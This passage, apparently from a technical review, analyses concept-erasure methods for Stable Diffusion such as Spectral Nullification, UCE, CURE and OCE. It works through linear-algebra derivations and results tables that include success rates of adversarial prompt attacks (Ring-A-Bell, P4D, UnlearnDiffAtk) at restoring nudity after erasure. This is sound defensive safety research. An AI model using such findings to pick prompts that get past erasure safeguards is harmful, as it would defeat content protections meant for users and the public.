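Bae and colleagues also generated images with every component outside the signature set to zero, to see what the signature contains. The images for Van Gogh and Picasso showed the patterns of each artist's style without a scene. Those for neon light showed glowing outlines like those of a neon sign, and those for nudity showed complete human figures with their surroundings.

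Bae and colleagues conclude that the model encodes content more holistically than style. But the nudity signature may instead include many components for drawing people in general. The removal results give this some support, because the model produced either clothed figures or empty scenes when the signature was zeroed. Bae and colleagues say that all other visual attributes survived, but the empty scenes lost the person as well as the nudity.

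They used Jaccard similarity to measure how much two signatures overlap. It is the number of components the signatures share divided by the number in at least one of them, so it ranges from 0 for signatures with nothing in common to 1 for identical ones. For signatures containing 10% of the components, they describe the similarity between different concepts as relatively low, with a visible overlap between Van Gogh and Monet. These similarities should be compared with the value expected by chance rather than with zero. Two random sets that each contain 10% of the components share 1% of all components on average and together cover 19%, which gives a similarity of about 0.05. For sets of 20%, it is about 0.11.

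Related concepts may share components, which would explain the overlap between Van Gogh and Monet. Because of this overlap, zeroing the components for Van Gogh also removes part of what the model uses for Monet. Erasing several concepts at once adds other difficulties.

Two more checks concern meaning. In one, Bae and colleagues took the difference between the averaged embeddings with and without nudity, and kept only the part that lies along the signature's input directions in a given head:

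Δĉ = Σ_{i∈S} (vᵢᵀ Δc) vᵢ, with Δc = c̄_concept − c̄_base

They compared the result with all 49,408 tokens in CLIP's vocabulary. For the two highest-scoring heads, the closest tokens included "nude", "naked", "topless", "nsfw" and some related terms. This shows that the selected directions preserve the meaning of Δc. But Δc came from adding a word for nudity to a prompt, so some of that meaning would probably survive projection onto other directions. A comparison with random components would show how much the selection adds.

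The other check used t-SNE, which plots high-dimensional data in two dimensions. Before the edit, head outputs for base prompts and concept prompts formed separate clusters. Zeroing the top 10% of components made the clusters overlap. The scoring rule nearly guarantees this, because it selects the components that make the outputs differ the most. The overlap confirms that the selection worked as intended, but gives little information about the finished image.

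### Removing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4

Bae and colleagues switched to Stable Diffusion 1.4 to compare Spectral Nullification with other methods. They zeroed the top 20% of components for nudity and generated images from five sets of prompts that tend to produce it. One of the sets, Ring-A-Bell, comes in three versions. The attack success rate is the percentage of prompts for which NudeNet, an automatic detector, found nudity in the image. For image quality, their project page gives the FID on 1,000 captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with descriptions.

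The comparison includes four methods that involve training: Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), Concept Ablation (CA), MACE and SDID. CA trains the model to treat the target as a more general concept, MACE combines LoRA with direct changes to cross-attention, and SDID learns directions in the model's internal features. UCE and RECE compute new cross-attention weights from a formula. The comparison also includes Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) at medium and strong settings, and SAFREE, which moves the prompt's embedding away from unsafe directions.

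| Method | I2P | MMA | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell K16 | Ring-A-Bell K38 | Ring-A-Bell K77 | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 25.03 | 68.10 | 69.76 | 50.70 | 97.89 | 94.74 | 87.37 | not given |
| ESD | 13.04 | 24.80 | 50.24 | 26.06 | 76.84 | 78.95 | 74.74 | 38.95 |
| CA | 19.30 | 58.50 | 63.41 | 44.37 | 88.42 | 88.42 | 84.21 | 26.02 |
| MACE | 25.56 | 66.00 | 68.29 | 50.70 | 89.47 | 95.79 | 93.68 | 33.38 |
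| SDID | 23.12 | 62.00 | 66.83 | 48.59 | 95.79 | 91.58 | 84.21 | 39.74 |
| UCE | 8.06 | 41.00 | 38.05 | 21.13 | 22.11 | 18.95 | 21.05 | 34.43 |
| RECE | 4.24 | 25.00 | 21.46 | 9.15 | 10.53 | 9.47 | 7.37 | 40.00 |
| SLD-Medium | 8.38 | 48.70 | 43.90 | 23.94 | 68.42 | 60.00 | 50.53 | 32.09 |
| SLD-Strong | 2.33 | 7.70 | 11.71 | 7.04 | 18.95 | 10.53 | 6.32 | 41.34 |
| SAFREE | 6.26 | 29.90 | 38.54 | 14.79 | 65.26 | 55.79 | 45.26 | 40.71 |
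| Spectral Nullification | 4.24 | 17.60 | 18.54 | 8.45 | 41.05 | 35.79 | 30.53 | 40.67 |

Spectral Nullification did better than SLD-Medium, SAFREE and all four trained methods on every prompt set, but worse than SLD-Strong on every set. On Ring-A-Bell, it also did much worse than RECE and UCE. Its rate on the K16 version was 41.05%, almost four times RECE's. It tied with RECE on I2P and did better on the remaining three sets, though by less than one point on UnlearnDiffAtk.

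Its image quality was among the worst. Seven of the nine other methods had a lower FID, and the other two, SAFREE and SLD-Strong, had slightly higher ones. The project page says that the FID of 40.67 matches existing methods, which is fair for the stricter ones but not for CA, UCE or SLD-Medium. Without a value for the unedited model, we also can't tell how much of each score comes from the erasure. The most awkward comparison is with RECE, which also needs no iterative training but has a slightly lower FID and does much better on Ring-A-Bell.

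Bandara and colleagues give identical attack rates for Spectral Nullification, so their table isn't an independent replication. They also add new measurements of the damage, using CLIP score, which measures how well images match their captions. On 1,000 COCO captions, the average score fell from 31.54 for the unedited model to 30.64. Their example images of harmless subjects, such as a fire station and a bearded man, show changes in colour, layout and fine detail.

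With a smaller signature of 8%, the CLIP score recovered more than half of the drop caused by the larger signature, to 31.16, but the attack success rate on P4D rose from 18.54% to 43.27%. Zeroing the components ranked between 8% and 20% therefore does a great deal to remove nudity but also harms ordinary pictures, so shrinking the signature doesn't separate the two effects.

The method worked less well on other concepts. Bandara and colleagues tested 36 of them, 12 in each of three categories. They used 20 prompts per concept and a CLIP-based classifier to determine whether the concept was still visible.

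| Category | Spectral Nullification: still visible (%) | SLD-Strong: still visible (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Content (nudity, blood, weapons and others) | 38.5 | 28.3 |
| Objects (church, dog, guitar and others) | 45.2 | 33.4 |
| Styles (Van Gogh, anime, pixel art and others) | 54.8 | 44.1 |

The absolute numbers need some caution, because Bandara and colleagues were proposing a successor to the method and give no rates for the unedited model on this test. The order of the categories is still surprising. The edit failed most often on styles, which had the cleanest signatures in the images that Bae and colleagues generated from the signature alone. A signature can evidently contain a recognisable version of a style without containing everything the model uses to produce it.

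### Does removal show where a concept is stored?

Bae and colleagues take the success of the edit as evidence that the model encodes concepts in these components. But zeroing a fifth of all components could also make a detector find less nudity simply by damaging the pictures or removing the people from them. A control could zero an equal number of random components, ideally ones that contribute as much to ordinary prompts, but the paper doesn't report one.

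The paper has evidence besides the removal results. Raising α above 1 strengthened the concept, which would be unexpected if the components only kept images coherent, and images made from the signature alone show recognisable styles. Together, these results make a good case that the signature carries information about the concept, but they don't show that the concept is found only there.

In their work on language models, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that a successful edit does not by itself show that the edited component was necessary, or even the best place to edit. Wang and Veitch (2025) then gave an example of evidence that looked strong but was misleading, in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* From a language model's 1,024 attention heads, they chose the 16 whose activations best distinguished truthful answers from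 false ones. Adding a fixed direction to the output of those heads made the model more truthful. The same procedure at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect, so the choice of heads seemed to matter.

Wang and Veitch next trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. Edits at random heads often worked as well as those at the chosen heads, and about as well as edits not restricted to particular heads. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, each of five was enough on its own, and none of the five had looked promising beforehand.

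Their result doesn't transfer directly, because a trained edit can add new behaviour almost anywhere, while zeroing can only remove what a component already does. But the result does show that a control with random components wouldn't settle the question. If zeroing random components left nudity intact, that would show that the scoring rule is a good way to choose what to zero, but a different edit elsewhere might still work equally well. One could test this by training the spectral shifts of the previous section only on components outside the signature. If they erased the concept just as well, the signature would be one of several suitable places to intervene.

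A model can also stop responding to a concept's name and still be able to draw the concept. Spectral Nullification leaves the convolution and self-attention layers unchanged, although they play a large part in generating the image. For that reason, ESD-u trains them to erase nudity. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between erasures that steer a model away from a concept and erasures that destroy its ability to produce it. Zeroing OV components weakens a route from the text to the image, but the 41.05% success rate on Ring-A-Bell shows that the edited model can still draw the concept. Similarly, *Finding DoRI* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025) found that pruning the weights supposedly responsible for a memorised training image often hid the image without removing it.

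### What averaging and fixed attention leave out

The score uses the average of a prompt's token embeddings, but the model never uses that average during generation. Suppose the concept raises a component's projection by 3 at one token and lowers it by 3 at another. The average doesn't change, so the component scores zero, yet a head that attends mainly to the first token passes on nearly the full increase. Averaging also dilutes the effect of a concept that changes only one or two tokens.

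How much this matters probably depends on the concept. *Uni-AdaVD* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets the values of selected tokens to zero in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Zeroing the subject tokens removed the cartoon dog Snoopy, but zeroing the end-of-text tokens, which follow the last word, worked better for nudity. In CLIP's text encoder, each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens, so information about the whole prompt accumulates towards the end. An average over all positions includes that information and may suit nudity reasonably well, but it is a worse match for Snoopy. For named subjects, *Uni-AdaVD* uses the embedding of the last subject token instead, and one could make the same change to Spectral Nullification's scoring rule.

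The score also leaves out the attention weights. A component can rank high in a head that hardly attends to the concept's tokens, and zeroing it then has little effect. Bandara and colleagues avoided this problem by recording what the cross-attention layers added to the image features during generation, with the attention weights included. They still found that some heads contributed much more than others. The five most active of the 128 heads in Stable Diffusion 1.4 accounted for 23.0% of the contribution for content, 22.3% for objects and 18.0% for styles, compared with 3.9% under an even spread. The other 123 heads still accounted for more than three quarters of the contribution in each case.

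An experiment by Zhou and colleagues gives some support for concentrating on values and leaving attention alone. In the newer model FLUX, they swapped either the values or the keys between a prompt for a cat and a prompt for a dog. Swapping the values changed the animal, while swapping the keys changed little. But a cat and a dog can occupy the same place in a picture, so the experiment is weaker evidence about concepts that also change the layout.

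Because the edit leaves the attention weights unchanged, a head that gives 0.7 of its attention to "nude" at some position still does so afterward, but most of what it used to add there may now be missing. The head does not shift that attention to "woman" or "beach", so the position receives less information from the text. This may be one reason why some of the edited images came out empty.

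## What singular-value edits can and cannot express

Trained spectral shifts and Spectral Nullification choose their numbers in different ways, but both keep a matrix's singular vectors and change only its singular values. Every matrix they can produce has the form

W′ = U diag(s) Vᵀ = Σᵢ sᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

where the directions uᵢ and vᵢ come from the original matrix W and only the list s is free. A matrix with 320 rows and 768 columns has 245,760 free numbers. In its singular value decomposition, 194,400 of them determine the input directions, 51,040 determine the output directions, and the remaining 320 are the singular values. Editing the singular values therefore uses about 0.13% of the freedom in the matrix.

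The formulas from here to the discussion of Orthogonal Concept Erasure are derived from linear algebra rather than taken from published results. They apply to one matrix at a time and represent the concept by a single direction.

### The closest edit to removing one direction

Let c be a vector of length 1 that stands for the concept, such as the difference between the averaged embeddings with and without it, scaled to that length. The matrix

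T = W(I − ccᵀ)

removes c exactly. The factor I − ccᵀ subtracts from any input its part along c, so Tc = 0, and an input perpendicular to c gives the same output as before. No smaller change to W sends c to zero, if the size of a change is the sum of its squared entries. Any such change must turn c into −Wc, so its size is at least ‖Wc‖², and −Wccᵀ has exactly that size.

Removing c exactly can still damage other concepts. If another concept's embedding r has cᵀr = 0.6, the edit subtracts 0.6 Wc from its output, whether or not that part mattered for the target. Upman et al. raise this objection to methods that remove a direction from the attention values.

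To find the singular-value edit closest to T, write aᵢ = vᵢᵀc for the projection of c onto the i-th input direction. The squares aᵢ² add up to 1 over all input directions, including those that W ignores. Measured in the directions of W, the entry of T that links input direction vⱼ to output direction uᵢ is

uᵢᵀ T vⱼ = σᵢ(1 − aᵢ²) if i = j, and −σᵢ aᵢ aⱼ otherwise

A singular-value edit can match the entries with i = j and has to leave all the others at zero. The closest edit is therefore

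sᵢ = σᵢ(1 − aᵢ²)

and its squared distance from T is the sum of the squared entries it misses:

Σᵢ Σ_{j≠i} σᵢ² aᵢ² aⱼ² = Σᵢ σᵢ² aᵢ² (1 − aᵢ²)

These values of sᵢ are never negative, so the ReLU in SVDiff would not stand in the way.

The closest edit usually leaves some response to c. Its output is W′c = Σᵢ sᵢ aᵢ uᵢ, where sᵢ is the i-th edited singular value and aᵢ is the projection of c onto the i-th input direction. The output directions uᵢ are perpendicular, so the terms cannot cancel, and the output is zero only if sᵢ = 0 wherever aᵢ ≠ 0. In a trained matrix hardly any aᵢ will be exactly zero, so removing the response completely would mean deleting nearly the whole matrix.

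### A two-by-two example

Let W have the rows (2, 0) and (0, 1). Its singular values are 2 and 1, and its input and output directions are the coordinate axes. Let the concept be c = (1, 1)/√2, which has a₁² = a₂² = 0.5. The closest edit halves both singular values, giving the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0.5). The table shows the outputs for (1, 1), which points along the concept, and for (1, −1), which is perpendicular to the concept and whose output should not change.

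| Edit | Output for (1, 1) | Output for (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | (2, −1) |
| Exact removal | (0, 0) | (2, −1) |
| Closest singular-value edit | (1, 0.5) | (1, −0.5) |
| First singular value set to 0 | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |
| Both singular values set to 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The closest edit halves the response to both the concept and the harmless input. No other choice of s weakens one response more than the other, because the outputs are (s₁, s₂) and (s₁, −s₂), which always have the same length. More generally, the squared length of W′x is Σᵢ sᵢ²(vᵢᵀx)², which doesn't depend on the signs of the projections vᵢᵀx. If the projections of two embeddings differ only in sign, every singular-value edit weakens both responses by the same amount.

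The squared distance from exact removal is 2.5 with no edit and 1.25 with the closest singular-value edit. Setting both singular values to zero gives 2.5 again, so by this measure deleting the matrix is no better than leaving it unchanged.

### Few directions or many

If c lies along a single input direction, zeroing that component removes c with zero error. If c spreads evenly over m components, each aᵢ² is 1/m, and the closest edit leaves a share 1 − 1/m of the response, which is half for two components and 90% for ten. Zeroing all m components would remove the response to c, but also the response to the m − 1 other independent directions in the space their input directions span.

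Spectral Nullification takes the second approach. A signature of 15 to 20% is about 10 to 13 of the 64 components in an average head of Stable Diffusion 2.1, so concepts in that model use more directions than the ideal case of one per matrix.

The method's ranking of components is justified when c points along the difference between the two averaged embeddings, because deleting the highest-scoring components then leaves the smallest response to c for a given number of deletions. In this case, the score of component i is proportional to σᵢ|aᵢ|. After the edit, the squared response to c is the sum of σᵢ²aᵢ² over the remaining components.

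The ranking limits damage less well. Component i contributes σᵢ²aᵢ² to the squared distance from T if it is kept and σᵢ²(1 − aᵢ²) if it is zeroed, so zeroing it reduces the distance only if aᵢ² is above one half. At most one component in a matrix can meet that condition.

This comparison is too harsh, however, because it counts damage in all input directions equally, and the embeddings of real prompts don't fill the space evenly. Let ρᵢ be the average squared projection of retained prompts onto vᵢ. One can then minimise the average squared change in their outputs plus λ times the squared response to c:

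Σᵢ (sᵢ − σᵢ)² ρᵢ + λ Σᵢ sᵢ² aᵢ², which gives sᵢ = σᵢ ρᵢ / (ρᵢ + λaᵢ²)

If λaᵢ² is 1, a component that retained prompts use heavily (ρᵢ = 9) keeps 90% of its strength, while one they use little (ρᵢ = 0.1) keeps 9%. A concept can therefore spread over many input directions and still be easy to remove, as long as retained prompts make little use of them. The nudity signatures don't fully meet this condition, since shrinking the signature from 20% to 8% improved ordinary pictures but also brought back much of the nudity.

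The derivations limit how selectively editing a single matrix can erase a concept, but they don't rule out erasing a widely spread concept with trained shifts. The network has many layers and is non-linear, so the concept may disappear from the image while every matrix still responds to it, and changes in one layer can compensate for what another layer still passes on.

### Heads or whole layers

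How far a concept spreads across components also depends on which matrix one decomposes. A layer that outputs 320 numbers through eight heads has 40 components per head, or 320 in total. The layer's stacked value matrix also has 320 components, but their directions are different. Bandara and colleagues note that the rank of a head's OV matrix cannot exceed the width of the head. Each of these heads can therefore read at most 40 of the 768 dimensions of a text embedding.

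Suppose a layer has two heads with one output each. The first head's row is (3, 4), so it responds only to the direction (0.6, 0.8), with a singular value of 5. The second head's row is (5, 0), so it responds only to (1, 0), also with a singular value of 5. Stacking the two rows gives a matrix with input directions (2, 1)/√5 and (1, −2)/√5, whose squared singular values are 40 and 10.

| Concept to remove | Squared error, heads decomposed separately | Squared error, stacked matrix |
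|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 5.76 | 8 |
| (2, 1)/√5 | 8 | 0 |

Neither decomposing the heads separately nor decomposing the stacked matrix is always better. The first concept matches an input direction of the first head, so decomposing the heads separately works better. The second matches a direction of the stacked matrix, so editing that matrix's singular values can remove it without error.

Editing heads separately has a practical advantage, though, because changing one head doesn't change the others' weights. This matters if a few heads contribute disproportionately to a concept, as Bandara and colleagues' measurements indicate. Including the output matrix W_O generally doesn't change the set of inputs a head can respond to, but it gives different perpendicular directions within that set.

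### Orthogonal Concept Erasure

*Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (OCE, ICML 2026) instead rotates a matrix's outputs without changing its singular values. This approach is partly motivated by the cat experiment mentioned earlier, in which halving the key and value matrices had almost no effect, but a small rotation of each layer changed the animal.

In the experiment's third condition, rotating every column of a matrix independently, which changes the angles between columns, badly damaged the whole image. The paper calls the columns neurons and concludes that concepts depend mainly on the neurons' directions, while general image quality depends on the angles between them. Ordinary edits of the form W + Δ change the neurons' directions, angles and lengths. Multiplying the whole matrix by one orthogonal matrix P (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) changes only the directions.

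In terms of the singular value decomposition, the edited matrix is

PW = Σᵢ σᵢ (Puᵢ) vᵢᵀ

so OCE changes the output directions and keeps the singular values and input directions. It has limits of its own. The output for any embedding keeps its length, since ‖PWc‖ = ‖Wc‖, so a rotation can redirect a concept's output but can't silence it. The angle between the outputs for two embeddings also stays the same. If P turns the output for "cat" towards the old output for "dog", the output for "dog" has to move as well.

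OCE computes P from a formula. For each target, the user names an anchor, a related concept to replace it, such as "dog" for "cat". The simplest version looks for the P that brings PWc_target close to Wc_anchor while keeping PWc close to Wc for retained embeddings. Both requirements go into one matrix:

M = Σ (Wc_anchor)(Wc_target)ᵀ + W K Wᵀ

where K is a weighted sum of ccᵀ over retained embeddings. Some of these come from the captions of everyday photographs, and others from neighbours of the target. Replacing all the singular values of M with 1 gives the best P.

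With many targets, these one-to-one matches conflict, so OCE works with the space spanned by the targets' outputs. Let Π be the projection onto that space and Π_a the projection onto the corresponding space for the anchors. The first term of M becomes −λ(I − Π_a)Π, where λ sets the strength of the erasure. This term pushes each target direction away from the part of it that lies outside the anchors' space. When erasing 100 celebrities, the change cut recognition of the erased faces from 7.59% to 3.44% and raised recognition of the others from 91.37% to 94.42%.

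### Results and the claim about direction

The table shows the main results on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The object figures are averages of a CLIP classifier's results over ten classes, each erased in a separate model. The celebrity figures come from a face recogniser, tested on 100 erased people and 100 others. FID measures how much images for ordinary captions differ from those of the unedited model. *SPEED* is another method that computes its edit from a formula, but it adds a change to the weights instead of rotating them.

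| Method | Erased object recognised (%) | Other objects recognised (%) | Erased celebrities recognised (%) | Other celebrities recognised (%) | FID after erasing 100 celebrities | Time for 100 celebrities (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 98.6 | 98.6 | 99.17 | 97.51 | – | – |
| ESD | 18.2 | 86.8 | 18.84 | 24.16 | 17.24 | 1,800 |
| UCE | 13.5 | 98.4 | 58.67 | 76.79 | 28.07 | 2.1 |
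| MACE | 8.5 | 97.4 | 8.02 | 91.60 | 20.92 | 1,800 |
| SPEED | 12.8 | 98.4 | 5.21 | 92.67 | 18.40 | 5.0 |
| OCE | 2.7 | 98.6 | 3.44 | 94.42 | 18.33 | 4.3 |

OCE had the best overall balance on both tasks. Its lead was smaller on artistic styles, where ESD weakened Van Gogh and Monet more but also changed ordinary images more. On the newer model FLUX, OCE reduced the success rate of the Ring-A-Bell attack for nudity from 93% to 43%. The time for SPEED excludes the preparation of its retained concepts.

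On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the same attack succeeded 5% of the time against OCE, far less often than Bae and colleagues reported for Spectral Nullification. But the two tests aren't comparable, since the attack's success rate against MACE was also 5% in OCE's test but around 90% in Bae and colleagues' test.

The results only weakly support the claim that ordinary additive edits disturb the model's geometry too much. UCE and SPEED both make additive edits, yet they preserved other objects almost as well as OCE did, and SPEED came within two percentage points of OCE on the retained celebrities. The image damage in the third condition came from rotating every column separately, which disturbs the geometry far more than an edit aimed at one concept does.

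*Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (OCE) edits only the key matrices in its erasure experiments, whereas the cat experiment changed both keys and values. Rotating a key changes how much attention the token receives, but not what the token contributes. OCE's success therefore shows little about whether singular-value edits to OV matrices would work, because those edits don't change the keys. *SPEED* (2025) edits only the value matrices and reports that this is enough to erase a concept.

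The scaling test is more closely related to singular-value edits, but only when a concept spreads evenly over all of a matrix's components. The closest edit then scales down the whole matrix, as in the two-by-two example, where it was exactly half of W. The test on cats suggests that such an edit would hardly affect the picture, which agrees with the derivation's conclusion that the method fails on widely spread concepts.

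Scaling the singular values by different factors also changes the output's direction. Setting the first singular value in the example to zero rotates the output for the concept by 63 degrees. If the singular values stay non-negative, the angle can't exceed 90 degrees, because the dot product of the old and new outputs, Σᵢ σᵢsᵢaᵢ², can't be negative. The paper's distinction between direction and magnitude therefore doesn't match the distinction between singular vectors and singular values. Bae, Jo and colleagues provide a direct counterexample, in which scaling selected components weakened or strengthened the concept.

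### Wider spaces of edits

Lingam, Tejaswi and colleagues (2024), in *SVFT*, extended singular-value training by letting a component's input direction feed other components' output directions. They keep U and V fixed and train a matrix M between them:

W′ = U(Σ + M)Vᵀ

where Σ here is the matrix with the singular values on its diagonal. If M is diagonal, this is ordinary singular-value training, except that a singular value may become negative and flip the sign of its component. An entry mᵢⱼ off the diagonal connects input direction vⱼ to output direction uᵢ. If every entry is trainable, W′ can be any matrix at all. The user limits the number of parameters by fixing in advance which entries can change.

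Removing a concept exactly requires M to have entries mᵢⱼ = −σᵢaᵢaⱼ. In the two-by-two example, M has the rows (−1, −1) and (−0.5, −0.5), so Σ + M has the rows (1, −1) and (−0.5, 0.5). The edited matrix maps (1, 1) to zero and still maps (1, −1) to (2, −1). A concept spread over ten components needs 100 such entries.

One of SVFT's standard patterns of trainable entries is a band along the diagonal, which connects only components whose singular values are close in rank. The components that carry a painter's style appear across the whole range of singular values, so a band would miss many of the connections between them. One could instead train every entry that connects two components in the concept's signature.

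Lingam and colleagues tested the method mainly on language models. They trained Gemma-2B on mathematics and measured its accuracy on GSM-8K, a set of school-level word problems. Training only the singular values, about 0.2 million numbers, gave 40.34%. Adding randomly chosen off-diagonal entries, for a total of 6.4 million numbers, raised this to 50.03%, close to the 52.69% from training all 2.5 billion weights. On MATH, a harder set of problems, the same change raised accuracy only from 14.38% to 15.56%. These experiments didn't test whether the off-diagonal entries also help a model forget.

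The same comparison included BOFT, which multiplies weights by a trained orthogonal matrix made of smaller blocks. BOFT used 1.22 million parameters and reached 36.01% on GSM-8K, less than training the singular values alone. So changing directions doesn't always work better than changing strengths, at least when few parameters are trained.

Bałazy, Banaei and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-XS*, restricted training to a small square block. They take the r components with the largest singular values and train a full r × r matrix R between their directions:

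W′ = W + U_r R Σ_r V_rᵀ

Here U_r and V_r contain the first r output and input directions, and Σ_r contains their singular values. The number of parameters is r², however large W is. SEMU has nearly the same form, but takes its directions from the gradient of a forgetting loss.

On six language-understanding tasks with the model RoBERTa-large, LoRA-XS averaged 84.27 points at rank 4 with about 1,500 parameters and 88.69 at rank 25 with 60,000. Ordinary LoRA reached 87.82 with 800,000. Bałazy and colleagues found that the components with the largest singular values worked better than those with the smallest. Using the largest is doubtful for erasure, because the block can't weaken the response of any component outside it. Selecting the block from the concept's signature would be more suitable.

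The table compares these spaces for a matrix with 320 rows and 768 columns, assuming that the matrix responds to c at all.

| Edit | Free numbers | What it can change | Can it remove one direction c exactly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular values | 320 | The strength of existing components | Only if c is one of the input directions |
| LoRA-XS, rank 25 | 625 | All connections among 25 components | Only if c lies within their input directions |
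| LoRA, rank 1 | 1,088 | One new pair of directions | Yes |
| Rotation of the outputs | 51,040 | All output directions, but no strengths | No |
| SVFT with every entry trainable | 245,760 | Everything | Yes |

An edit with more parameters isn't necessarily more suitable. A rotation has about 160 times as many free parameters as a list of singular values, but it can't remove any direction the matrix responds to.

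Training more parameters does not always do more damage, and which weights a method changes can evidently matter as much as how many. When Xiong and colleagues increased LoRA's size from 1.6 to 50 million parameters on WikiArt, the model adapted better and its FID on ordinary images stayed near 18.7. SaRA, which trains individual small weights, adapted much better still at 50 million, but its FID rose from 18.48 to 55.71.

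A rank-1 LoRA can remove a direction c from a weight matrix W exactly, because the required change, −(Wc)cᵀ, is the product of one column and one row. If c is known, the LoRA doesn't need training. Anyone with the original weights can compute Wc, so the eraser module has to store only the 768 numbers in c, and the same c works for every cross-attention layer. Spectral shifts for the key and value matrices require more than 20 times as many numbers. But a concept is rarely captured by one known direction, which is why Das Biswas and colleagues compute a subspace from several token embeddings.

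## Projecting out a subspace computed from concept embeddings

Several erasers apply a singular value decomposition to embeddings of prompts that name the concept, rather than to the weights. They then multiply the weights by a matrix that removes or weakens the main directions of those embeddings. The Spectral Eraser in CURE, from Das Biswas and colleagues, works this way, so "spectral" can refer to this kind of edit as well as to edits of the weights' own singular values.

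### Unified Concept Editing

CURE builds on earlier edits that need no decomposition. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, introduced UCE, which computes new key and value matrices for the cross-attention layers in a single step. For each target embedding cᵢ, the user names a replacement concept with embedding cᵢ*. The user can also list retained concepts with embeddings rⱼ. UCE then finds the matrix W′ that minimises

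Σᵢ ‖W′cᵢ − Wcᵢ*‖² + Σⱼ ‖W′rⱼ − Wrⱼ‖²

The first sum is small when the edited matrix gives each target the output its replacement had before the edit. The second is small when the outputs for retained concepts stay the same. Gandikota and colleagues use a replacement such as "art" to erase an artist and an empty prompt to erase nudity. If a name has several tokens, they match its last token to the last token of the replacement.

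The objective is quadratic in W′, so setting its gradient to zero gives the answer directly:

W′ = W [Σᵢ cᵢ*cᵢᵀ + Σⱼ rⱼrⱼᵀ + λI] [Σᵢ cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σⱼ rⱼrⱼᵀ + λI]⁻¹

The λI terms come from a small added penalty on changes to W. Without them, the second bracket is invertible only if the listed embeddings span all 768 dimensions. *Empty SPACE* (2026), which turns UCE into an iterative method with sparse weights, notes that this penalty also helps preserve other concepts.

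With one target c of length 1, no retained concepts and a very small λ, the formula becomes W(I − (c − c*)cᵀ). If c* were zero, this would be W(I − ccᵀ), the exact removal of one direction described in the previous section. UCE can therefore be seen as the same removal, with the original output for c replaced by the output for c*.

Gandikota and colleagues tested how the method scales on a set of 1,000 artists, erasing some and listing the rest as retained. The FID on 30,000 COCO captions was 14.49 for the original model and 15.09 after erasing 100 artists, but 72.40 after erasing 500. A matrix with 768 columns can meet at most 768 independent requirements exactly. The 1,000 artists exceed that limit however many are erased, so the formula can only meet their requirements approximately.

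### How CURE builds its operator

UCE treats each listed embedding as a separate requirement, whereas CURE finds the directions that a group of embeddings shares and needs no replacement concept.

1. Insert the target into a few short templates, such as "photo of" and "portrait of", and run them through the text encoder. Three to five prompts are enough, according to Das Biswas and colleagues. The resulting token embeddings, about six for "cat", become the columns of a matrix E_f.
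2. Decompose it as E_f = Σᵢ τᵢ bᵢ wᵢᵀ. Each bᵢ is a direction in the space of text embeddings, and τᵢ is large if the embeddings extend far along it. CURE typically keeps five directions at most and makes no further use of the wᵢ.
3. Compute each direction's share of the total, eᵢ = τᵢ² / Σⱼ τⱼ², and turn it into a weight

fᵢ = βeᵢ / ((β − 1)eᵢ + 1)

where β sets the strength of the erasure (the paper calls it α).

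4. Combine the directions into P_f = Σᵢ fᵢ bᵢbᵢᵀ. If there are retained concepts, build P_r from their embeddings in the same way.
5. Replace every key and value matrix in the cross-attention layers with

W′ = W(I − P_f + P_f P_r)

Suppose the embeddings have three directions with shares of 80%, 15% and 5%. The table shows how much of each direction the edit removes when there are no retained concepts.

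| Strength β | Main direction | Second direction | Third direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| 2 | 89% | 26% | 10% |
| 5 | 95% | 47% | 21% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 100% |

P_f is strictly a projection only in the last row. Das Biswas and colleagues use β = 2 for most concepts and β = 5 for unsafe content, and at these settings the edit shrinks the directions but doesn't remove them.

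The main direction may also contain more than the target concept. Spectral Nullification compares a prompt that contains the concept to one that doesn't, so whatever the two share cancels out. CURE decomposes the embeddings directly, including words like "photo", so anything that all prompts share can end up in b₁.

### The difference from editing the weights' singular values

Both kinds of edit multiply W from the right by a matrix that shrinks certain directions of the text embedding. For a singular-value edit, this follows from rewriting it as

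U diag(s) Vᵀ = W V diag(sᵢ/σᵢ) Vᵀ

for the components with σᵢ above zero. The difference is in the choice of directions. A singular-value edit can shrink only along the input directions vᵢ of W itself, whereas CURE shrinks along the directions bᵢ of the concept's embeddings. A full projection amounts to zeroing singular values only if each input direction that W responds to lies either entirely inside the removed subspace or perpendicular to it.

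In general, projecting out a subspace changes both the singular values and the singular vectors. In the earlier example, removing the concept (1, 1)/√2 exactly changed the rows (2, 0) and (0, 1) to (1, −1) and (−0.5, 0.5). The singular values changed from 2 and 1 to 1.58 and 0, and the remaining input direction is (1, −1)/√2, at 45 degrees to both original directions.

This freedom solves the problem of a concept that spreads over many input directions. But CURE uses the same operator in every layer, so it treats a direction that a layer amplifies the same way as one that the layer shrinks to almost nothing. It also edits both the keys and the values, so it changes where the heads attend, which an edit to the OV matrices does not do.

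### CURE's results

The edit takes about two seconds on an A40 graphics processor, compared with one second for UCE and roughly 4,500 for Erased Stable Diffusion. It changes 2.23% of the model's parameters. Das Biswas and colleagues used no retained concepts in their main tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the term P_f P_r was zero.

NudeNet found 646 exposed body parts in the images that the original model generated from 4,703 prompts, one image per prompt. It found 126 in UCE's images, 66 in RECE's and 11 in CURE's. For ten classes of object, CURE reduced a classifier's recognition of the erased class from 78.2% to 1.3%, while recognition of the other classes stayed at about 79%. UCE did almost as well, with 2.6% for the erased class. The two methods differed much more on Van Gogh's style, which GPT-4o still recognised in 95% of UCE's images, the same as for the original model, but in only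 30% of CURE's.

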